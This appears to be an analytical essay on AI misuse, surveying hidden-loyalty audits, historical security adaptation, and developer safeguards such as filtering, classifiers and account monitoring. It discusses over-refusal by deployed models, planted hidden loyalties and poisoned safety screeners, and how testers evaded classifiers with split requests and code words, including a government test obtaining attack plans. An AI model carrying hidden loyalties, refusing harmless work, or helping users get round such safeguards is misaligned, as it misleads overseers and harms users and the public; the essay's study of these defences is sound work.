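Auditing is the most developed of these. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing audit methods. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and does not reveal it when asked. Researchers know which behaviour was implanted in each model, so they can measure how often an audit finds it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) covers the related problem of stopping attackers from planting loyalties through the training data.

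Hidden loyalties may be easier to catch than misalignment. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that an attacker would probably instruct an automated AI researcher to instil the loyalty, so investigators could search the records of instructions given to such systems. Different companies' models are unlikely to share the same hidden loyalty, so one company's model could help check another's. Few enough people could plausibly benefit that auditors could test for loyalty to each of them.

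These advantages are smaller against someone who controls the company. An insider could delete the records or corrupt the model that monitors other models. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 doctored training examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a model that screens for dangerous requests. A chief executive or president who appoints the auditors can ignore what they find, unless the auditors also report to a court, a legislature or someone else with the power to act.

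## How quickly security institutions adapted to earlier technologies

The allocation claim relies partly on a prediction that police, treaties and security services will adapt to AI misuse in time, even where they can't handle it yet. The best evidence on this is how long they took to adapt to earlier dangers.

For each of six cases, the table gives the event that made the danger clear, the first response that at least partly worked, and the first rule that legally bound the people or governments posing the danger. The delays in brackets count from the date of the event.

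| Danger | Event that revealed it | First working response | First binding rule | What prompted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | First international inspections, 1962 (17 years) | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, March 1970 (25 years) | More countries getting the bomb |
| Biological weapons | Japanese plague attack on Ningbo, China, October 1940 | None able to find a secret state programme | Ban on possession in force, March 1975 (34 years) | The United States giving up its own programme in 1969 |
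| Synthetic DNA | Poliovirus made from mail-order DNA, July 2002 | Joint screening standard among suppliers, 2009 (7 years) | None in the United States, Britain or the EU (24 years so far) | Published experiments and press reports |
| Chemical terrorism | Sarin attack in Matsumoto, June 1994 | Police raids on the cult, March 1995 (9 months) | Japanese law against sarin, April 1995 (10 months) | The attack on the Tokyo underground |
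| Computer intrusion | Morris worm, November 1988 | First emergency response team, late 1988 (weeks) | US law already in force; Budapest Convention in force, July 2004 (almost 16 years) | The worm, then growing cross-border crime |
| Hijacking of US airliners | First diversion to Cuba, May 1961 | Screening of all passengers, January 1973 (almost 12 years) | US law against air piracy, September 1961 (4 months) | A run of hijackings, then several violent ones |

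Some of the starting dates are debatable. The first recorded hijacking was in Peru in 1930, but hijacking did not become frequent in the United States until 1968. The delay before universal screening was more than 42 years if counted from 1930 and about five if counted from 1968.

### A quick law and a slow solution

Hijacking is the clearest case of a government passing a law against a threat long before it found a way to stop it. On May 1, 1961, a passenger with a knife and a revolver forced an airliner bound for Key West to fly to Havana. No American law penalised hijacking at the time, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Moments and Milestones*. By August 10, there had been four more hijackings or attempts. On September 5, President Kennedy signed a law that prescribed death or at least 20 years in prison for hijacking (Kraus, 2022, *From FAA Peace Officers to Air Marshals*).

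The other early measures were small. The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) trained some of its safety inspectors as armed guards, but only 12 joined at first, and they flew as guards only when an airline or the FBI asked. Kennedy also wanted every airliner to have a locked cockpit door strong enough to keep an attacker out, but airlines fitted such doors only after September 2001.

Severe penalties did not stop a new wave of hijackings that began in February 1968. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Aviation Security* gives the US government's count as 364 worldwide from then until the end of 1972. According to Koerner's *The Skies Belong to Us* (2013), airlines had enough influence in Washington to block any measure that might inconvenience their customers. An FAA task force therefore looked for a measure that most passengers wouldn't notice. Its psychologist, John Dailey, studied more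 than seventy hijackings and wrote a checklist of suspicious behaviour for ticket agents. In a trial at nine airports, the agents picked out 1,268 of 226,000 passengers for a metal-detector search, and 24 of those were arrested on weapons or drugs charges.

Airlines began using the checklist voluntarily in late 1969. There was one American hijacking in January 1970 and one in February, far fewer than a year earlier. But the system depended on busy ticket agents. That June, two agents in Phoenix with a long queue and a broken metal detector hurried everyone through, including a man with a pistol and a can of gasoline. He demanded $100 million, and others soon copied him. The airline had no plan for a ransom demand because the industry had assumed hijackers only wanted to be flown somewhere.

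After Palestinian militants seized and blew up four airliners in September 1970, President Nixon announced a force of armed marshals, and the government planned to have 4,000 of them. Airlines fought the ticket tax that would have paid for the marshals, the tax failed in the Senate, and as few as 800 marshals were on duty at a time. American airports had about 14,000 departures a day, so 800 marshals guarding one flight each per day would have covered less than 6% of flights.

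Universal screening came only after hijackers had killed a ticket agent in October 1972 and, the next month, threatened to crash a plane into a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The FAA issued an emergency rule in December, and full screening of passengers and hand luggage began on January 5, 1973, according to CFR Education. No one hijacked a scheduled American airliner again until September 1976. Screening was probably a large part of the reason, but not all of it, because Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to return or prosecute hijackers.

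Aviation defences did not keep up with later attackers. In 1999 government inspectors reported that they had repeatedly got into secure areas of airports, but there had been no American hijackings since early 1991, so there was little pressure to change. Crews had been taught to cooperate with hijackers, which was sensible when hijackers generally did not plan to die. The hijackers of September 11, 2001 intended to die with the passengers, and they carried small knives, which the rules allowed.

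### Nuclear and biological weapons

Governments took 25 years to bring a binding limit on the spread of nuclear weapons into force. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. Its inspectors made their first visit in 1962, and at first they saw only what governments chose to show them. The Cuban missile crisis and China's first test in 1964 helped persuade the two superpowers that they shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

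Later reforms also followed failures. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporting countries responded by agreeing on stricter rules for nuclear sales. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency approved a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites, in countries that accept it.

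The slow response was fairly successful. Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credits this to a robust nonproliferation regime. Alliances also helped, since countries such as West Germany and Japan had less need for a bomb under American protection. Governments also had time to make mistakes and correct them, because building a bomb still required a large industrial effort.

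The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding ban with no means of checking whether countries comply. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned the use of biological weapons in war, but countries could still make and keep them. Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, which made a wider ban easier to negotiate. Countries signed the convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975.

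The Soviet Union, one of the convention's original sponsors, expanded its secret biological weapons programme at about the same time. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president acknowledged the programme in 1992, after about 17 years of treaty violations on an enormous scale.

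Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating inspections in 1995. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing company secrets and work on biological defence. In response to the anthrax letters two months later, Congress tightened the rules for American laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The treaty talks did not recover, and the convention still has no inspectors.

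### DNA, sarin and the Morris worm

In July 2002 scientists at Stony Brook in New York reported that they had made working poliovirus from pieces of DNA ordered by post. In 2006 The Guardian bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA the same way. Leading suppliers agreed in 2009 on a common way to screen orders, and the American government published voluntary guidance a year later. In 2017 Canadian scientists showed that the danger had grown when they announced that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is much larger than poliovirus. No one is known to have killed anybody with a virus made this way, so legislators have never had to explain a disaster, and American screening has stayed voluntary.

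Japanese police had about nine months between Aum Shinrikyo's two sarin attacks. For much of the summer of 1994 they suspected a Matsumoto resident who had reported the first attack and whose wife was among the victims. In July, people living near the cult's compound in another prefecture complained of a foul smell. Police found traces of sarin in the soil there by the end of the year, and a national newspaper reported the finding on January 1, 1995. But each prefecture had its own police force, and officers were wary of moving against a legally recognised religious group. They planned raids for March 22, but the cult expected the raids and attacked the Tokyo underground on March 20.

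The raids went ahead two days later, and Parliament banned making or possessing sarin in April. This is one of the fastest responses in the table, but it still came too late, because nine months was long enough for the attackers to try again.

Computer security experts reacted fastest. On November 2, 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled perhaps 6,000 computers, around a tenth of those then on the internet. Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency funded an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team collected reports of attacks, told computer owners how to fix the flaws, and put experts in touch with one another, none of which required new legal powers. Prosecutors convicted Morris under a law that Congress had already passed in 1986.

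International law adapted far more slowly. The Budapest Convention, which commits countries to outlaw computer crimes and help one another investigate them, opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect in 2004, but Russia never joined. Although the first response team was useful within months, intrusion is still a common crime almost four decades later.

### What made adaptation faster or slower

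Institutions most often adapted after a visible disaster, but they usually responded only to that particular disaster. Congress outlawed hijacking within four months because newspapers reported every case, and airlines began screening everyone only after hijackers became more violent. Nobody had died from synthetic DNA, and rules for screening it have taken much longer. Waiting for a disaster is a bad way to learn about an attack that could kill millions the first time it succeeds.

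Physical choke points helped security institutions respond to hijacking and nuclear weapons. Every hijacker had to walk through an airport, and every nuclear bomb needed uranium or plutonium, so guards and inspectors knew where to look. The Morris worm had no such choke point, but its victims got help quickly because the internet was small and its administrators mostly knew and trusted one another. That advantage disappeared as the internet grew.

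Adaptation is also faster when few companies have to change, but only if they agree or the government compels them. A small number of airlines carried most American passengers, but they resisted for years because they expected security measures to drive customers away. DNA suppliers agreed to screen without a law requiring it, since a terrible attack using their products could ruin the whole industry. This led to a standard in seven years, but it did not bind every supplier. Voluntary measures tend to come sooner but leave gaps, as happened when airlines used Dailey's checklist.

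Institutions can adapt before a disaster happens. After biologists learned to combine DNA from different species in 1973, leading researchers called for a pause in the riskiest experiments and met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on precautions. Government guidelines followed in June 1976, about three years after the discovery. But the researchers were worried about accidents, which nearly all of them wanted to prevent. Precautions that depend on goodwill are much less effective against someone who wants to cause harm.

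### The disasters nobody could study

History may make institutions look more capable than they are, because people can study only the technologies that civilisation survived. If each of six technologies had an independent 20% chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of surviving all six would be about 26%. Yet any historian alive afterwards would see six survivals out of six, and might conclude that institutions always adapt in time.

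Slow adaptation matters most for nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and another officer talked him out of it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was not signed until six years later. If that officer had not been aboard, the 25 years it took for the treaty to take effect might not look tolerable.

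The bias is weaker for smaller catastrophes, since most people would survive a disaster that killed ten million and could record it. No terrorist has caused a disaster of that size with any of these technologies, which is evidence that something has protected us. But some of that protection, as with biological weapons, may have come from the difficulty of the attacks rather than from institutions.

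Six cases are also too few to show what causes fast adaptation, and they are not a random sample. They are well known partly because something went wrong. The sample leaves out dangers that institutions dealt with quietly or that never became serious, and including them would probably make institutions' record look better.

### The adaptation buffer

Whether a delay of seven or twelve years matters depends on how soon attackers can use a new technology. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time available to adapt the "adaptation buffer". It begins when the most advanced models gain a dangerous ability, or when people can clearly foresee that they will, and ends when models with that ability are widely available.

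The buffer exists because training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, so only a few companies can do it, while reproducing an ability that already exists rapidly gets cheaper. According to Toner, something that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a powerful gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. A terrorist who wants help with a known virus needs only a model that is good enough for that task, even if better ones exist.

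This is why Toner rejects permanent restrictions on access, which Hendrycks and two co-authors had proposed. If each year's advances reduced the uranium needed for a bomb, inspectors who started by watching enrichment plants would eventually have to watch everyone with a large garden, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Restrictions on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective. Toner would prefer to delay the spread for a limited time and use the delay to improve software security, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had similarly argued that controlling who develops and obtains AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

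Among the six historical cases, only the sarin raids and the computer response team came within two years. If AI gave novices a new way to make a pathogen in January 2027 and the method spread by January 2029, a response as slow as DNA screening would not arrive until 2034, leaving five years of exposure. Slow institutions can still succeed if a dangerous technology takes long enough to spread. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb four years after the United States, before any international inspectors existed, but terrorists have not acquired one in more than eighty years because fissile material never became cheap.

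Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay releasing the weights of a dangerous model, which postpones the buffer's end, and they can test how much a model would help an attacker, which gives earlier warning. Based on OpenAI's tests at the time, she thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun in 2025. If she was right, and if the buffer lasts about two years, much of it has passed.

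She acknowledges that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She also says that several new threats could arrive together, and that hospitals and power companies may be too slow to change even with two years' notice.

Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI takeover than against misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in the wrong hands but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. This supports part of the case for working on misalignment rather than misuse. But her hope that society can adapt to misuse depends on several large and urgent projects, many of which have barely started, and not on institutions continuing as they are.

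### The chip rule of November 2026

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow military uses of AI. The ban did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips over the internet. Seven months later, CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) described this gap but advised against closing it because controls seemed unworkable and might do harm. iFlytek, which the United States had blacklisted for its part in the surveillance of Uyghurs, was already renting chips it was not allowed to buy, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*.

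Officials spent the next three years considering what to do. The Commerce Department asked for public comments in October 2023. Heim and Egan (2023) pointed out in their reply, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, that a government can control rented computing more precisely than chips already exported. In January 2024 the department proposed that American cloud companies monitor their customers (Welch and Fist 2024, *Can BIS Control the Cloud*). A broader rule issued in January 2025 included some limits on cloud access, but the Trump administration dropped it before it took effect. The House of Representatives passed two bills on the subject, and the first stalled in the Senate.

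In May 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) described the Chinese company Tencent's $1.2 billion deal to use 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips through a Japanese provider. Renting chips this way was still legal at the time.

The new rule appeared on November 16, 2026, a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. His resignation followed scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026)). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Commerce Department's announcement (BIS, 2026) mentions only advances in cloud computing, but those had been obvious for years, so the scandal more likely explains the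 timing.

The rule took effect on November 19. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's speed. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

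It therefore took three and a half years to go from a public description of the gap to a binding rule. This was a fairly easy case in some respects, since one company makes most of the chips and officials had known about the problem almost from the start. But chip makers and cloud companies wanted to keep their customers, and there were serious arguments for waiting. Tan lists several: American agencies might learn about Chinese AI by monitoring rented computers, China could retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals, and a threat to cut off access stops being useful once it is carried out.

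Part of the delay was thus deliberate, rather than a failure to understand the technology. That makes it weaker evidence that institutions can't move faster, but it is still relevant to whether they will. Governments facing a future danger from AI will again have to consider trade, diplomacy and intelligence, and a deliberate delay helps an attacker as much as an accidental one.

### The request to pause cryptography research

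Officials moved much faster when AI threatened encryption. Banks, websites and messaging services protect data with mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers that someone multiplied together. In summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's AI testing centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

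The administration asked AI companies to pause cryptography research, partly because it feared China would steal the work. According to the New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied.

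On December 2 the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rely on different mathematics. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings, won't publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

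The statement does not mention a pause. It defends testing models for these abilities because finding a weakness early gives defenders time. It also endorses the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies and the NSA may therefore disagree about how to use the buffer. A pause would keep a dangerous method from being developed and stolen, but continuing the research would show defenders which systems to replace first.

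Only about half a year passed between the first private warnings and public advice on what to do. It helped that few companies had the ability, that they reported it voluntarily, and that the NSA employs many of the people best able to understand their findings. Most importantly, replacement encryption already existed. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor had shown that a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use. The American standards agency began a competition for alternatives in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. The quick response in 2026 therefore relied on thirty years of preparation for a different threat, and no comparable defense is ready for most kinds of AI misuse.

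Organisations also have to act on the advice before it protects them. Every bank, hospital and government office has to find and replace its old encryption, and even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, spies can store encrypted messages and read them later if they find a way to decrypt them. A request to American companies does not bind laboratories abroad, and nobody knows when one of them will find the same weaknesses. If a foreign laboratory found them in 2028 and most organisations finished replacing their encryption in 2031, attackers would have three years to exploit them.

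## Misuse safeguards that only AI developers and researchers can build

Even governments that adapt quickly can't install some protections against AI misuse by themselves. Keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data requires access to the data before training begins. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests requires access to its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Stopping a dangerous conversation while it is happening requires access to the live traffic between the model and its users. Only the company that runs the model can make every user go through a filter. If a security company built a filter around a model it rents, an attacker would rent the model without the filter.

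*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the research institute GovAI with the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), sorts current practice into five kinds of safeguard on three levels. It is about attackers who don't work for a government, and covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Level | Safeguard | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|
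| Model | Filtering the training data | The data, before training |
| Model | Further training, for example to refuse requests | Model weights |
| Deployment | Monitoring requests, answers and accounts | Live traffic |
| Deployment | Restricting access | Control over who uses the model |
| Governance | Tests before release | The unreleased model |

Some of these safeguards are much harder to change than others. *Position* (2026), a paper warning that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit, rates the computing power needed as very high for filtering, moderate to high for further training, and negligible to moderate for controls on live traffic. The warning matters when the misuser is a government, because a state that can order a company to remove texts about pathogens can also order it to remove texts about a massacre.

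### Filtering the training data

A language model that never reads about a subject during training will know little about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on text with the biology most relevant to weapons removed.

Their filter began with a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program searched the training data for these terms and flagged every document that contained two or more, which was less than 10% of the total. In the main phase of training, the researchers discarded every flagged document. In a shorter final phase, they tried two versions of the filter. One again discarded every flagged document (9.4%). The other used a small AI classifier to read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, which reduced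 the share discarded to 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers then asked the models questions about harmless knowledge closely related to biological weapons. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as if they had guessed. Filtering did not make them noticeably worse at unrelated subjects.

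But a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. On a 1,000-question test, the filtered models did well once the researchers supplied the scientific abstract containing the answer. An AI agent that can search the web might fill gaps in its knowledge the same way, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could do that search without the agent. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, which didn't help and often raised the models' scores.

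O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had published exactly what it removed or how well the filter worked. Filtering probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. The knowledge needed to build a virus is a small part of what a general model learns, but programmers fixing security flaws need much the same knowledge as attackers exploiting them.

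### Training models to refuse

After the main training, developers train a model further on examples of how it should behave, and reward it for refusing dangerous requests. This adds almost no computation to each answer, because no second model has to check the conversation. Too much of this training makes the model refuse harmless requests, such as help with chemistry homework.

Refusal training works against people who ask directly but is weak against those who try to get round it. When Anthropic researchers tested a Claude model without other protection on a set of jailbreaks that were new to it, it refused only 14% of them. One likely reason is that the model still has the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research finding that further training usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities.

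A newer method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing whenever the model handles harmful material. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering on ordinary tests and also stopped models from using dangerous information the researchers had supplied. Combining the two methods protected better against several kinds of attack than either did alone.

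### Classifiers that watch the conversation

Developers can also have separate AI models, called classifiers, read each conversation and stop it if it becomes dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains them. The researchers start with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what the model may discuss. For example, it may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model with no refusal training then writes examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, then train the classifiers to tell the allowed ones from the forbidden ones. If a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples.

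In the first design, one classifier checked the user's request. A second estimated, after every token (a word or part of a word) of the model's answer, whether the complete answer would be harmful, so it could stop the model partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype safeguard and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version blocked more than 95% of the jailbreaks in an automated test and raised the refusal rate on Claude's real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but running the model took 23.7% more compute.

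Attackers found weaknesses in this design too. They hid pieces of a request in harmless text, or had the model answer in code words, so that neither classifier flagged the exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the request. This was more secure but used 50% more compute, so they added a first check that needs little compute and passes only suspicious conversations to the stronger classifier.

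In the final version, the first check is a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already calculated. If h is the list of numbers inside the model at a given token, the probe calculates

w · h + b

where training has set the weights w and the constant b. A high result means the conversation is probably harmful. During training the researchers averaged the result over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one alarming word would not be enough to condemn a harmless conversation. Using a mid-sized open-weight model as an example, they calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

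About 5.5% of traffic goes to the second stage, where a larger classifier scores the conversation. The system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. An outside security company could not build the probe for Claude, because only Anthropic can see the model's internal calculations while it answers a customer.

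The table compares the four designs. A method counts as a serious weakness if it got useful answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
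| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model. The improvement in cost is well established, but the improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time even if it were no better than the first design. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

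An attacker who gets past the classifiers may get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two ways of disguising requests on a test of graduate-level science, and Claude's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The difference between the two worried them, since attackers could look for a disguise that weakens the model less than either of these.

### Wrongly refused requests

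Safeguards for the strongest models have caught many more harmless requests than the 0.05% in the table suggests. In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass some requests about cybersecurity and other risky subjects to a weaker model instead of refusing them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company admitted that some of these requests would be harmless, and said it had set the safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model sooner.

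In August, Anthropic cut the number of requests blocked by Fable 5's biology safeguards by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The model still would not help with virology or toxicology that could be used for harm. The size of the cut suggests that the earlier safeguards had blocked many requests about ordinary biology.

Fable 5.1 followed in September, along with Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026) noted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, in Anthropic's own comparison, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Fable scored lower because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the company chose a wider safety margin because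 the new model was better at hacking. It accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work, though they made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch.

These losses matter for safety as well as convenience. Someone defending a hospital's network asks many of the same questions as someone attacking it, so a safeguard that blocks both may leave the hospital less secure.

### Monitoring accounts

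Classifiers check one conversation at a time, but an attacker can spread a plan over several weeks and accounts, so developers also employ people to look for suspicious patterns. These investigators can't follow up every warning. If one conversation in a million belongs to a serious plot, a classifier that catches it but wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest would produce about 500 false alarms for each real one. To tell which are real, investigators need a user's earlier conversations, payment details and links to other accounts, most of which only the company has.

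OpenAI traced Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that used ChatGPT, and said on October 8, 2026, that it had banned the accounts behind them, The Record reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026). According to OpenAI, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

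OpenAI could examine the operators' requests to ChatGPT directly, while police would have had to seize their computers or ask the company for its records. But the bans came only after some of the Russian campaign's claims had spread far enough for officials to deny them. The operators also relied on traditional tactics that a ban doesn't affect, and they could move to another company's model or run an open-weight one themselves. Neither campaign was close to a catastrophe, but the case is still useful evidence about who can detect misuse, because someone planning a much worse attack with a company's model would leave the same kind of record.

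### Restricting access to vetted users

If a model's most dangerous abilities are also useful, a developer can reserve them for people it has checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's current arrangement, in which anyone can use Fable, while organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Those that qualify have fewer legitimate requests refused, but the problem remains for everyone else, including good independent researchers whom the company can't easily check.

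O'Brien and colleagues suggest a neater version of the same idea, in which a company could filter dangerous biology out of a model's training data and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users' models can search. A jailbreak would then achieve much less, because the model itself would contain little dangerous knowledge.

Vetting is good at keeping out strangers but not insiders. Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the anthrax case, would probably have passed any check on his credentials. Restricting access therefore also requires monitoring the people who have it.

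### Tests before release

Developers test a model before release to decide which safeguards it needs. GovAI places these tests at the governance level because they don't block anything themselves. They take staff time and may delay a release, but they don't cause the model to refuse users' requests.

Anthropic concluded from its tests that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, though not with certainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. That uncertainty is reasonable, because written tests were poor predictors of what beginners could do in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

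Outsiders can do some of this testing if a company lets them. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies both tried to break versions of Anthropic's classifiers. In Britain, such access depends on the company's goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models among ten gaps in the country's approach. Even with those powers, an inspector who found a weakness would usually have to ask the developer to fix it.

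### GAO's covert test

Most of the figures so far come from developers testing their own safeguards. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an independent test. In spring 2026, GAO staff posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, then the four most widely used AI platforms. They asked two of the platforms for help with an attack intended to kill many people, and the other two for help with an attack on the electricity grid.

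The safeguards on all four platforms reacted by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO staff got past them with common techniques. Each platform produced a usable attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO staff checked that the plans were workable through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, but GAO says the platforms put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. Company officials generally said they would keep improving safety.

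GAO's test is strong evidence that the safeguards of early 2026 could not stop a persistent user from planning a conventional attack. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, because Anthropic trained its constitutional classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which GAO didn't test. GAO also didn't test the models released since then, or have a second team plan the same attacks without AI, so the weeks or months it uses for comparison are an estimate.

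Developers have put their strongest safeguards on the kinds of misuse where a single successful attempt could kill the most people. That is a sensible priority for preventing catastrophes, but the test suggests that safeguards against other kinds of misuse are weak. It also suggests that detecting misuse is easier than preventing it, since every platform detected something wrong and still gave the user what they wanted.

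### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards stop working once a developer releases a model's weights. Users can then retrain the model or run it on their own computers, where no classifier screens their requests and no company monitors their accounts. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of retraining or fewer can undo existing safety methods for open-weight models, and people sometimes do this by accident. For example, circuit breaking, one of these methods, quickly stopped working when the researchers retrained models on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

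Filtering lasted much longer. The researchers retrained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had removed, in up to 10,000 steps, and the models still knew much less of it than a model trained on unfiltered data. But this retraining took only 17 hours on two advanced chips, and a rich group could afford far more. Every combination of defences in the study failed when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied it with the relevant texts. The models were also far smaller than today's best, so filtering might protect a leading model better or worse than these results suggest.

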